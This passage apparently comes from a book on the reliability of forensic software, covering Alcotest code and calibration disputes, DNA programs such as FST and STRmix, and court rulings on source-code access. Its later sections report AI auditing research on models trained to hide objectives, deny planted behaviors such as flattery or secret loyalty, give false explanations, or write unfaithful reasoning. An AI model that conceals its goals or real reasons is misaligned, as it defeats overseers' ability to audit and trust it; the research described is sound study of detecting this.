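The same question came up in Massachusetts, where Kirk Camblin and 61 other defendants challenged the same model of Alcotest. One of their experts ran the code through a static analysis tool, which examines a program without running it and flags patterns that often indicate mistakes. The expert reported more than 7,000 errors and 3,000 warnings, according to *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (Gaziano, 2017).

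After a hearing, the trial judge found that the code had minor flaws but that the chance of a falsely high result was "on the magnitude of a million to one". By the 3/N rule, supporting that rate through testing would take about three million tests with no falsely high results. On appeal, Camblin shifted his main argument from the code to the claim that the machine could mistake other substances for alcohol, and he lost.

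Another group of cases, known as *Ananias*, concerned the newer Alcotest 9510. In February 2017, after a ten-day hearing that covered about 600 defendants, the judge found that the machine could produce reliable results but that the state had not calibrated it reliably. The state police's Office of Alcohol Testing had no written calibration procedure until September 2014, and the judge found that staff had passed on the method by "word of mouth around the lab". He presumptively excluded results from machines calibrated between June 2011 and mid-September 2014, but allowed later results because the office had a written procedure by then.

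### The Washington reviewers and Draeger's response

In Washington State, two defense experts, Robert Walker and Falcon Momot, reviewed the Alcotest 9510's code. Techdirt's *Roadside Breath Tests Are Just As Unreliable As Field Drug Tests* (2019) quotes their preliminary report, in which they called the machine "not a sophisticated scientific measurement instrument", and mentions a calculation error that might round some results up.

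The reviewers also objected that Washington had left out the breath-temperature sensor. Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* (2018) reports their estimate that breath one degree Celsius warmer than the assumed 34 degrees can raise a result by 6%, enough to turn 0.076 into just over 0.080. The New Jersey court had considered the same objection in *Chun*. It found little evidence that warm breath produces a falsely high blood-alcohol figure and declined to require the sensor, partly because other features of the machine tend to lower results.

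The reviewers, Walker and Momot, wrote that the state's settings had switched off a check on the surrounding temperature, but Draeger insisted that the machine would not give a reading outside its operating range. Testing a machine in a warm room would probably have settled this question of fact, but the reviewers had only the code and the settings.

They never finished the work. After they shared the draft at a conference of defense lawyers, Draeger accused them of breaking the protective order under which they had seen the code. According to Techdirt, the company told them to stop discussing the findings and to destroy every copy. The two sides settled, agreeing that the draft rested on incomplete data and that nobody should rely on it. The findings are therefore allegations, and no court tested them or Draeger's objections.

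### Rounding in Washington

Another discrepancy in the Washington machines became known in 2021. State rules required the machine to average a driver's four readings, round the average to four decimal places, and reject the test if any reading differed from that average by more than about 10%. Gordon McCloud (2024), in *State v. Keller*, explains that the machine had never rounded the average. It cut off the extra digits, as the state's own purchasing specification called for.

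The difference is at most 0.0001, but it can decide whether a test counts. For example, readings of 0.096, 0.095, 0.079 and 0.079 average 0.08725. Under the rule, this average is rounded to 0.0873, which permits readings up to 0.096. The machine cuts it off at 0.0872, which permits readings only up to 0.095, so it rejects a test that is valid under the rule. The reverse can also happen. With readings of 0.090, 0.090, 0.076 and 0.073, the 0.073 is too low under the rule, but the machine accepts it.

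State police reviewed about 81,000 past tests and reported eight that the machine had wrongly rejected and none that it had wrongly accepted, according to Kitsap County District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022). The practical effect was tiny, but the state toxicologist had sworn in 2015 that every approved machine followed the rule, and the state had used that declaration in thousands of hearings on drivers' licenses. The district court found that nobody outside the toxicologist's office had known otherwise until June 2021, years after Walker and Momot read the code.

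That court excluded all of the county's Alcotest results, and in 2024 the state supreme court reversed that ruling. Gordon McCloud explained that the rule did not require the machine itself to do the arithmetic, so the state could redo it at trial. This was the same remedy as in *Chun*, and it was possible in both cases because the machine prints its individual readings. Nobody could redo a DNA program's likelihood ratio by hand.

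### The failed worksheets in Massachusetts

The *Ananias* judge had ordered the Office of Alcohol Testing to hand over all its calibration worksheets before the 2017 hearing. These were checklists that staff filled in once a year while testing each machine on vapors of known strength. If a machine failed, staff put the unfinished sheet in its folder, left the machine idle for a while and tried again. After a second failure, they sent the machine to the manufacturer.

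The office gave the court 1,976 worksheets and said that these were all of them. Gaziano (2023) records in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* that the two sides later agreed that only 11 of those worksheets showed a failed calibration, and that the office had intentionally withheld another 432 that did. (Elsewhere the opinion says that the office produced more than 2,000 worksheets.) About 0.6% of the worksheets before the judge recorded a failure. With the withheld ones added, the figure was about 18%.

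The head of the office, Melissa O'Meara, told investigators that the failures had no bearing on any driver's case, because police never used a machine until it had passed. But a pass is weaker evidence that a machine works if staff can retry after a failure. Suppose a worn machine passes half the time by chance. Given two tries, it will pass at least once 75% of the time, and anyone who sees only the successful worksheet can't distinguish it from a machine that always passes. Repeated failures might also have revealed a problem with that model of machine or with the way the office tested it.

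The experts at the ten-day hearing could not have found this by studying the machine. It came out in August 2017, when an employee of the office testified in an ordinary drunk-driving case and the judge there found that the office had withheld failed worksheets for the machine in question. At about the same time, the *Ananias* lawyers obtained hundreds more through a public-records request. State investigators then found that scientists in the office had instructions to leave out failed worksheets when they answered requests for records. Prosecutors had not known this and had assured the judge that they had handed everything over.

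In 2019 the judge extended the exclusion to cover tests from June 1, 2011, to April 18, 2019, by which time the office had met conditions that included staff training and public access to its procedures. The state agreed to pay for notices to about 27,000 people. One defendant, Lindsay Hallinan, had admitted in 2013 to facts sufficient for a guilty finding, after her lawyer told her that a reading of 0.23 made the case unwinnable. In 2023 the state's highest court let her withdraw the admission. It also ruled that others in her position would not have to prove the misconduct again, and that prosecutors could not use their breath results at any new trial.

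The court based its ruling on the defendants' right to a fair hearing about the machine, which they could not have while the office hid its failures. The court did not find that these results were wrong. Hallinan's was nearly three times the limit, and a calibration error would have had to be enormous to explain it.

### A skipped thermometer in New Jersey

In New Jersey, a state police coordinator allegedly left out a step in calibrating Alcotest machines. To calibrate one, a coordinator heats solutions of known strength to 34 degrees Celsius, and the machine measures the vapor. A cooler solution gives off less alcohol, so a machine calibrated to read that weaker vapor as 0.10 will read drivers' breath too high.

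The procedure therefore called for a separate thermometer, traceable to NIST's standards, to confirm that the solution was within 0.2 degrees of the target. In 2016 prosecutors charged a coordinator who covered five counties with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Timpone (2018), in *State v. Eileen Cassidy*, counts 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines the coordinator calibrated.

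The state argued that the thermometer was unnecessary because two other probes measured the temperature during calibration and no other state with the Alcotest required a third. It said ten things would have to go wrong at once for a bad calibration to go unnoticed, but a special master, Joseph Lisa, found that three fairly minor errors could be enough. Draeger had made and calibrated both of the other probes, so the thermometer was the only temperature check that did not depend on the company. Brettell, who had designed the procedure, testified that he included the thermometer because he feared that kind of bias.

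The supreme court adopted Lisa's findings and held that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. Ten years earlier, in *Chun*, the same court had been reassured by the machine's success on known solutions, but a solution counts as known only if someone has confirmed both its temperature and its strength.

Code review in these cases produced a corrected formula for a small group of drivers and a list of improvements to the software. Calibration problems put the results of more than 47,000 people in doubt. A complete set of worksheets would not have revealed the overflow, so records aren't a better check in general. But reading them takes far less work than reading the code, and lawyers in Massachusetts needed no software expertise to see what was missing.

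### Wrong answer keys and unpublished scores

Tests of AI models can go wrong in the same two ways. A benchmark with mistakes in its answer key, like those that Vendrow and colleagues corrected, is the counterpart of a solution at the wrong temperature. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

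If all of those errors were wrong answers in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. A score of 97% would then be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce some of the key's mistakes to reach it, perhaps after seeing the key in training. Some of the errors are actually ambiguous questions that a model may get right by luck, so 93.5% is not a strict limit. An AI developer can calibrate against a bad standard for years without noticing if everyone else uses the same one.

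Withheld results are harder to detect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models publicly. The paper found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

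Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, and the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, that adds about 20 points without any real improvement. Chance also helps a worn breath machine that gets two tries at calibration, though by less.

The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said all developers were welcome to submit more models. Trying 27 versions and releasing the best is also fine if the versions really differ. New votes on the released version would gradually remove the effect of luck on its score, but only if the ranking relies on those votes and the company releases the version it tested.

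Unlike the Massachusetts office, the companies were not defying a court order. In most cases nobody can force an AI developer to disclose its failed runs, so outsiders rarely learn how many there were. If a leaderboard showed the number of private versions beside each score, readers could at least estimate how much of the score might be luck.

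## Reading the code of DNA programs and the insides of AI models

Courts could correct the Alcotest's results by hand, but nobody can do this with a DNA program's result, so defense lawyers argue that they need the program's source code even more. STRmix's developers answer that reading code is a poor way to find faults. Outside experts have read the code of STRmix, TrueAllele and a program that New York City's crime laboratory wrote for itself.

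### The loci that New York's program left out

The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the laboratory, began using its Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2011. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years. In one, prosecutors charged Kevin Johnson with possessing two guns that police had found in socks beside a refrigerator. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to show the code to Johnson's defense. Nathaniel Adams, who later testified for Anderson, reviewed it.

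Adams and his colleagues had a working copy of the program as well as its code. In an email quoted in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022), Adams says his team reran a sample called "Pen B" from the laboratory's validation study and got a different ratio from the one the laboratory had reported. They traced the difference to a function that made the program ignore some loci.

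*Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the rule FST uses to drop a locus. The program leaves a locus out if the population frequencies of all the alleles that appear there add up to more than 0.97 in any of four reference populations. This has the same effect as giving the locus a ratio of 1. The laboratory's published description of FST did not mention the rule, and the program did not alert users when it dropped a locus.

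Suppose the alleles found at a locus in a sample make up 97% of all the alleles in the population at that locus. About 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) then have only alleles that appear in the sample, so the locus provides little evidence about whether any of them contributed. The other 6% have at least one allele missing from the sample. For them, the locus is usually evidence of innocence, which FST discarded.

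Leaving out a locus can also help a defendant. Adams calculated that three omitted loci should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so omitting them made the evidence less than half as strong.

The laboratory added the function after it had validated the program. Soon after FST went into use, staff found a problem with its mathematics that could skew results. They took it offline, recoded parts of it, and resumed casework after what Eugene Lien, one of the laboratory's technical leaders, called a "performance check". They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, suggests that the function was a workaround. Allele frequencies at a locus could add up to more than 100%, for instance because laboratories assign a minimum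 frequency to rare alleles. FST avoided the problem by dropping any locus where the total came close to 100%.

Matthews and her colleagues, including Adams, also measured the effect by running FST with the function on and off. The function removed at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them.

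| Result for non-contributors | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Ratio above 1 | 23 | 23 |
| Ratio above 10 | 5 | 9 |

These counts support only a weaker claim than their conclusion that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. The number of false inclusions stayed the same, although a few became stronger. Among results that moved to a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale, 73 moved towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. Out of 1,245 comparisons, the function also changed three real contributors from included to excluded and one from excluded to included.

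*An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020), whose authors include Buckleton, tested a near copy of FST and also found a mixed effect. On average, dropping a locus helped the defendant when six alleles were present and hurt the defendant when five were.

The city stood by FST. Lien said in a 2017 affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology", so the laboratory had no duty to submit it to the commission. The laboratory also called Adams's criticisms cosmetic. The small average effect partly supports the city's defense. But a rule that removes data from almost a quarter of the validation mixtures is part of the method, and the published validation study described a different program from the one in use.

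### Fifteen faults in STRmix

STRmix's developers publish a list of the programming faults, or miscodes, that have affected its likelihood ratios. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, counts fifteen. When there were fourteen, STRmix (2021) reported how they had come to light:

| How the fault came to light | Faults |
|---|---|
| Users noticed an unusual result | 2 |
| The developers noticed an unusual result | 1 |
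| One user repeated intermediate calculations | 3 |
| The developers repeated intermediate calculations | 8 |
| An outsider reviewed the code | 0 |

In December 2014, analysts at Queensland's state health laboratory noticed the best-known fault. STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person and mixture in an ordinary run and in its database search. The developers issued a corrected version within two weeks.

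The fault occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances. The analyst had to assume that a known person, such as a victim, had contributed along with the suspect and at least one unknown person. It also had to be possible for the unknown person to have the same DNA profile as the known one, which could easily happen if the analyst assumed one contributor too many. Buckleton and his colleagues admit they encouraged this by wrongly advising laboratories that overestimating the number of contributors was safer than underestimating it.

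About 60 Queensland cases met the conditions. Buckleton and colleagues write that the ratio changed slightly in 23 of them and stayed the same in 37. STRmix's 2021 statement counts 24 amended reports and says the ratio was unchanged in some of them. Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion, so a fall from 900 billion to 300 billion would not appear in a report. The developers say Queensland corrected every report before its case was heard.

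STRmix (2016) reports that laboratories in South Australia and New Zealand checked about 20,700 past results and found 22 that needed attention. The largest change in a reissued South Australian report reduced a ratio from about 13 million to 500,000. The fault could move a ratio in either direction, but the South Australian count includes only calculations in which the correction favored the defendant, so the fault may have affected more than 22 results.

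The developers can measure a fault's effect by running the old and corrected versions on the same mixtures. STRmix (2020) describes such a test for a different fault, which had made the program confuse contributors who left similar amounts of DNA that had decayed to different degrees. The test made 90 comparisons with contributors and 1,410 with other people. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* cites that report in complaining that developers sometimes disclose a fault years after discovering it.

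### TrueAllele and its 170,000 lines

Outsiders know much less about TrueAllele's code. In the case of Lafon Ellis, the computer scientists Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) argued in *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* that it was "virtually certain" to contain flaws. They cited a 1999 encyclopedia article that put the average for professional programmers at six defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would contain about 1,020 defects.

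This is a good reason to expect some faults, but weak evidence that a particular ratio is wrong. The average covers software in general and doesn't show how many defects remain after testing or how many would change a result. Adams found the word "bug" 101 times in a 46-page log of changes to one TrueAllele component, but he noted that not all of the bugs seemed to matter much. Bove rejected the argument in Anderson's case because the defense had not connected the average to TrueAllele, despite having a change log and an expert who had seen the code.

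Heimdahl and Matthews had a better argument about what validation studies can show. Engineers distinguish validation, which means checking that they built the right system, from verification, which means checking that they built it correctly. A study on volunteers' DNA mostly tests the statistical model, and its results may not hold for untested inputs. They give the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* but cannot store a total above 4,294,967,295. It gives the right answer when *n* is 92,672 but the wrong one when *n* is 92,689.

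STRmix had a real fault of this kind, which could make it miscount when a run passed 2,147,483,647 steps. The developers corrected the fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it in later ones while making the code more efficient. Most affected runs stopped with an error message, but a few could finish and wrongly exclude a true contributor.

How much a reviewer can find depends on the working conditions. Heimdahl and Matthews objected that under the terms Cybergenetics first offered in the Ellis case, reviewers could not run the code, see the company's development records or consult other specialists. Adams and Matthews asked for an ordinary computer with the tools to build, run and analyze the program. They estimated that a reviewer can read effectively at about 200 lines an hour. At that rate, one person could read TrueAllele's code in 850 hours, or about five months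 of full-time work, while Perlin had estimated eight and a half years. They added that reviewers don't read such a program from the first line to the last.

Ellis's experts eventually reviewed the code, but the public has learned almost nothing about TrueAllele from their review. The expert who later testified for Anderson named no specific fault. There may have been nothing important to report, but that expert had wanted more access than the court allowed, and the protective order limited what anyone could say.

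### What testing finds and what reading finds

Buckleton and colleagues argue against relying on code review, citing 18 miscodes: 14 in STRmix, 2 in EuroForMix and 2 in the open-source program Lab Retriever. In each case, a programmer found the cause by examining a small section of code, but only after someone had noticed an odd result or repeated a calculation. They think defendants should be allowed to have the code reviewed, but doubt that a review without testing will find much.

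EuroForMix is their best example, because anyone can download its code. When the two development teams compared it with STRmix on a four-person DNA mixture, EuroForMix gave a true contributor a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, while STRmix gave the same person about 60 quintillion. Someone looking at the peaks at one locus could see that EuroForMix was wrong there.

The program normally keeps an entry for "any allele not seen in this sample". If the sample contained every allele in the frequency table, there was no such entry, but the program still added an index for it. This disrupted its handling of stutter. Buckleton and his colleagues could not see the mistake even after the program's main author had pointed them to the right lines. Correcting it changed the ratio by more than a factor of 1,000 in 9 of 52 comparisons with contributors to four-person mixtures.

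Lab Retriever's code was also public. One of its faults made the program treat any drop-out probability below 5% as 5%. Buckleton's team found this by testing the simplest possible case, a clean sample from one person.

STRmix's developers report that by 2021 independent experts had inspected its code three times without finding a miscode that affected its results. The developers concede that the code contained such miscodes at the time.

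These examples show that people reading code miss faults, but the count of 18 does not fairly compare reading with testing. Laboratories ran STRmix on thousands of samples, while outsiders inspected the code only three times, under restrictions. Even if an hour of reading found more faults than an hour of testing, testing would still have found most of them. The list also covers only programs that Buckleton and his colleagues had worked with, so it leaves out the Alcotest's overflow.

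The critics also overstate their case. Heimdahl and Matthews wrote that flaws in forensic programs, including STRmix, frequently went undiscovered until a court case led to a review of the code. That isn't true of the Queensland fault, which the laboratory's own analysts noticed. But they are right that validation studies can miss rare faults. If the Queensland fault affected 22 of 20,700 results, a study of 300 similar mixtures would have about a 73% chance of including no affected mixture. A study that included one might still miss the fault, because a tenfold change in a large ratio doesn't look wrong.

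Reading the code would have caught some faults more easily than testing. Early versions of STRmix set the starting point for their random numbers by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every calculation run during that hour started with the same random numbers. A reader who reached that line could have seen the problem, which tests run only in the daytime would have missed.

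Uncovering the FST function took both methods. The rerun of Pen B showed that something was wrong, but identifying the problem required reading the code. Buckleton and colleagues accept that a reviewer could have found the function without the rerun, because a comment above it describes what it does. Before the court order, the city had refused to release either the code or a working copy of the program, so outsiders could use neither method.

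FST also did what its programmers intended. So did the software in another of Buckleton's examples, which processed ozone readings from a NASA satellite launched in 1978. Its programmers had told it to leave out readings far from the expected range, so it did not report a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. British scientists found the loss from the ground in 1985. Buckleton and colleagues say no code review would have found an error, because the code worked as planned. That is true if reviewers check only whether a program follows its plan, but an atmospheric scientist who read the rule could have questioned leaving those readings out.

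A tester who shares the developers' assumptions can miss a bad rule. If both believe that a very low ozone reading must be a mistake, the software passes the test when it discards one. Reading the code is therefore especially useful for revealing developers' unpublished decisions. Repeating the calculations is better at revealing accidental errors like the one in EuroForMix.

Adams's review of STRmix fits this pattern. He testified that he learned important things about how the program works that he could not have learned from any other source. The judge in that case wrote that Adams had found potential problems that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". STRmix's developers point out that Adams did not say this in the testimony they quote, and a protective order kept him from giving details.

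### Why nobody can read a model's weights

A reviewer of FST could find the number 0.97 in the code, with a comment nearby explaining its purpose. A language model has nothing like this. The code that runs it is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. The model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted gradually during training.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that researchers often study, has about 70 billion weights. Reading them at 200 an hour would take one person about 175,000 years of full-time work. The reader would learn almost nothing, because no programmer chose the individual weights or wrote down what they are for.

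Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input, to try to work out what it is computing. A sparse autoencoder separates these numbers into patterns, many of which people can label with a topic or idea. Gradient attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if one part of the input changed slightly.

### Searching for a hidden objective

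In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a developer had hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even where those systems were known to be wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

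The result is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained clues to the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI system as the auditor. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to admit the behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

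The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and a method that altered activations to make the model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%.

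Some tools produced useful evidence, but the auditor sometimes neglected the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might do better, so these rates partly reflect Haiku 4.5's skill as an auditor. An expert reading a DNA program can have the same trouble, as Buckleton's team did with the faulty lines in EuroForMix.

A high score in such tests may also mean only that the models readily disclosed what the auditor was looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and had an AI auditor look for them by asking questions. The auditor's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias.

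In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two effects. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule that used one to four of ten facts. One model might decide whether to break a safety policy by checking the level of oversight, whether anyone was keeping logs, and the estimated risk. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give a false one based on other facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict that model's other decisions.

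When the explanations were true, asking the model why it had decided worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside it. When they were false or missing, gradient methods improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other well-known methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

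Here I measures how much the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's next decision from the examples and the explanation. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help.

The models were tiny by current standards, and their rules were far simpler than a real hidden objective. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the weak results more worrying, because methods that struggle with a four-fact rule are unlikely to solve the harder problem. The gains did come in models whose explanations could not be trusted, which is where auditors most need them.

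### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is far easier to read than the model's weights, but it may leave out what determined the answer, just as the published description of FST left out the rule for dropping loci.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the information passes through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the model takes a shortcut that bypasses the steps, though they may still look convincing. For reasoning to be faithful, the written steps must contain the information needed for the answer, and the model must use them. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

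Studies have found that a model's written reasoning is sometimes faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer, and sometimes not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the question. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other studies have found that a model can settle on its answer early and keep writing steps as if it were still deciding. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A long calculation that the model could only do by writing it down therefore deserves more trust than an explanation of a quick judgment.

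Some researchers hope to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the content of the written steps with the information passing through the model's layers, on the theory that the two develop differently when the reasoning is unfaithful. Such a detector would need testing on models whose real reasons are already known, like those in *Pando*. Even if it passed, it could still fail on models whose reasons were not planted by researchers.

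## Court rulings on access, and the draft rule for AI evidence

Outside experts can read a company's source code only if the company agrees or a judge orders it. Most American judges who have ruled on requests for TrueAllele's code have refused them. *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' own list of rulings, covers 24 cases and shows only two in which a court ordered the company to hand over its code and no higher court reversed the order. One was a New Jersey murder case, and the other was a Virginia case in which nobody moved to block the request. The list leaves out Lafon Ellis's case, where a federal judge ordered disclosure, and Anderson's, where the courts refused it.

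### New Jersey orders disclosure

One night in April 2017, two men fired handguns into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Conventional analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask. The other samples were too poor for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes the TrueAllele software. TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask, and did not link the other man to any sample.

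No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing under the Frye test. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code, and the judge refused. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Judge Fasciale's opinion held that when prosecutors rely on new DNA software, a defendant who shows a particular need for its code can see it under a protective order. To decide whether the need is real, trial judges should consider the reasons for the request, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything else relevant to the case.

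The ruling entitled Pickett to the program's code and to records of its design and testing, bug reports, change logs and the requirements, which set out what the program is supposed to do. Reviewers need the requirements to recognize some faults. For example, someone who finds a cutoff of 0.97 in a program like FST can't tell from the code alone whether the developers disclosed it.

Much of the dispute was about the conditions of the review. Prosecutors wanted the defense experts to work under supervision and take notes only by hand. They also wanted automatic liability of $1 million for any mishandling of the code, even by accident, and $3 million of insurance to cover it. Fasciale pointed out that a model order used in California patent cases, where the secrets can be worth far more, has no such penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Perlin had estimated that one person would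 need more than eight years to read the code, and Fasciale reasoned that supervised visits with pen and paper would therefore not allow a meaningful review. He left the exact terms to the trial judge, who issued a protective order that March.

Fasciale ordered access mainly because software can fail even when the science behind it is sound. Since a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, he concluded that the closest substitute was checking whether the code does what the method requires. None of the 36 validation studies before the court had done that, and Perlin had written six of the seven that had passed peer review. Upturn, a technology and justice group, added that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the state cited.

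Some of Fasciale's examples are weaker than this argument. Early in the opinion, he wrote that analysts discovered STRmix's faults after a court forced its developers to reveal the code, but he later conceded that testing had found them first. He also wrote that FST overestimated the likelihood of guilt, although reruns of the program showed a mixed effect. The FST example does support a narrower point, since the published studies had not mentioned the rule that Adams found in the program's code.

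### What Ellis's experts received

Three weeks later, Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, in Pittsburgh, followed the New Jersey court in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). She wrote in a three-page order that the DNA evidence was central to the case and that the *Pickett* analysis had persuaded her. Ellis's lawyers, unlike Pickett's, had subpoenaed Cybergenetics, and Ambrose refused the government's request to quash the part of the subpoena that asked for the code.

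*Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) quotes the protective order that followed. The order entitled the defense to the version of the code used in the case, all the outside software that code depended on, and the engineering documents. It also covered every record of crashes, bugs and unexpected results, including false inclusions. Those records would be TrueAllele's counterpart to the failed calibration worksheets in Massachusetts.

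Matthews, one of Ellis's experts, says the defense received much less. Cybergenetics supplied two computers. One ran TrueAllele but did not show its inner workings. The other held the source code, but the experts could not build a working program from it. Some files and outside components were missing, the files were in one flat collection instead of their original folders, and there were no build instructions. According to Matthews, one of the prosecution's own experts agreed that nobody could tell from this material which functions had processed Ellis's data.

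So the defense could run the program and read the code, but not with the same copy. The experts had no proof that the code they were reading had produced the program they were running, because a developer can change the code without changing the version number. They also couldn't follow the calculation for Ellis's sample step by step, as programmers normally do when looking for a fault. Finding FST's hidden rule had required both a rerun and a reading of the code.

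The prosecution argued that letting the experts build the program would put Cybergenetics' secrets at too much risk. Matthews replied that nobody had explained why building the code would expose more than reading it did. Although this is one side's account, the reply is a good one. A complete copy would be worth more to a thief but no easier to steal from a locked computer.

### The rulings that followed *Foley*

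The other line of cases began with *Commonwealth v. Foley*, in which a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele in 2012. The court reasoned that scientists can validate a computerized process without public access to its source code, and that publishing the code would harm the company's business. It noted that two studies of the program had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but did not mention that Perlin had written or co-written both.

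*Foley*'s reasoning about the public is also a poor answer to later defendants, who asked for private access under a court order. It nevertheless became the standard citation. The New Jersey Appellate Division named six later rulings, from California to Tennessee, that had relied heavily on *Foley* without examining its reasoning, and called the result a "house of cards". By then, eighteen courts had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code.

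One of the six was a 2015 trial ruling in New York against John Wakefield. On appeal, he also argued that he had a constitutional right to confront the software as a witness against him. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that TrueAllele's report counted as testimony, but that the witness was Perlin, whom Wakefield's lawyer could cross-examine. New York's highest court ruled against Wakefield in 2022. Nebraska's highest court had reached a similar result in *State v. Simmer* in 2019.

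In Anderson's case, Bove cited *Foley*, *Simmer* and *Wakefield* together as support for refusing access. This counted *Foley* twice, because *Wakefield*, the New York case, had relied on it. Bove also treated the 37 American cases that had admitted TrueAllele, and its use by about 400 organizations, as part of the proof that scientists generally accept it. But a judge who follows an earlier ruling adds little scientific evidence. Counting such rulings overstates the number of independent opinions, as does counting AI models that make the same mistakes.

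New York's highest court had given a similar warning in *People v. Williams*, a 2020 case about FST. It said that repeated court rulings could not establish a program's reliability, and that the lower courts should have looked for support from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

Bove had much more evidence than the *Foley* court. He had 42 validation studies, the results of five other programs, and the record of a hearing where defense experts testified. Judges who order disclosure also rely on each other's rulings. Ambrose adopted the *Pickett* analysis in a few lines without discussing its mistaken account of STRmix.

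Scientific reports can become authority in the same way. In *United States v. Russell*, a 2024 case about STRmix, the trial judge held no hearing on the program's reliability. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled this a harmful error, largely because of NIST's 2021 draft review. The court quoted the draft's concern that there were no established criteria for interpreting complex mixtures with little DNA. NIST deleted that concern from the final version, and Bove cited the deletion as one reason for not following *Russell*.

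### Why the Third Circuit refused access

Bove first considered testability, one of the Daubert factors. Following an earlier fingerprint case from his own court, he held that a method meets this standard if someone could test it objectively, whether or not anyone has. An expert's personal impression alone does not meet it, because a challenger has nothing to measure. He found that TrueAllele does, since laboratories can test it on samples whose correct answers are known.

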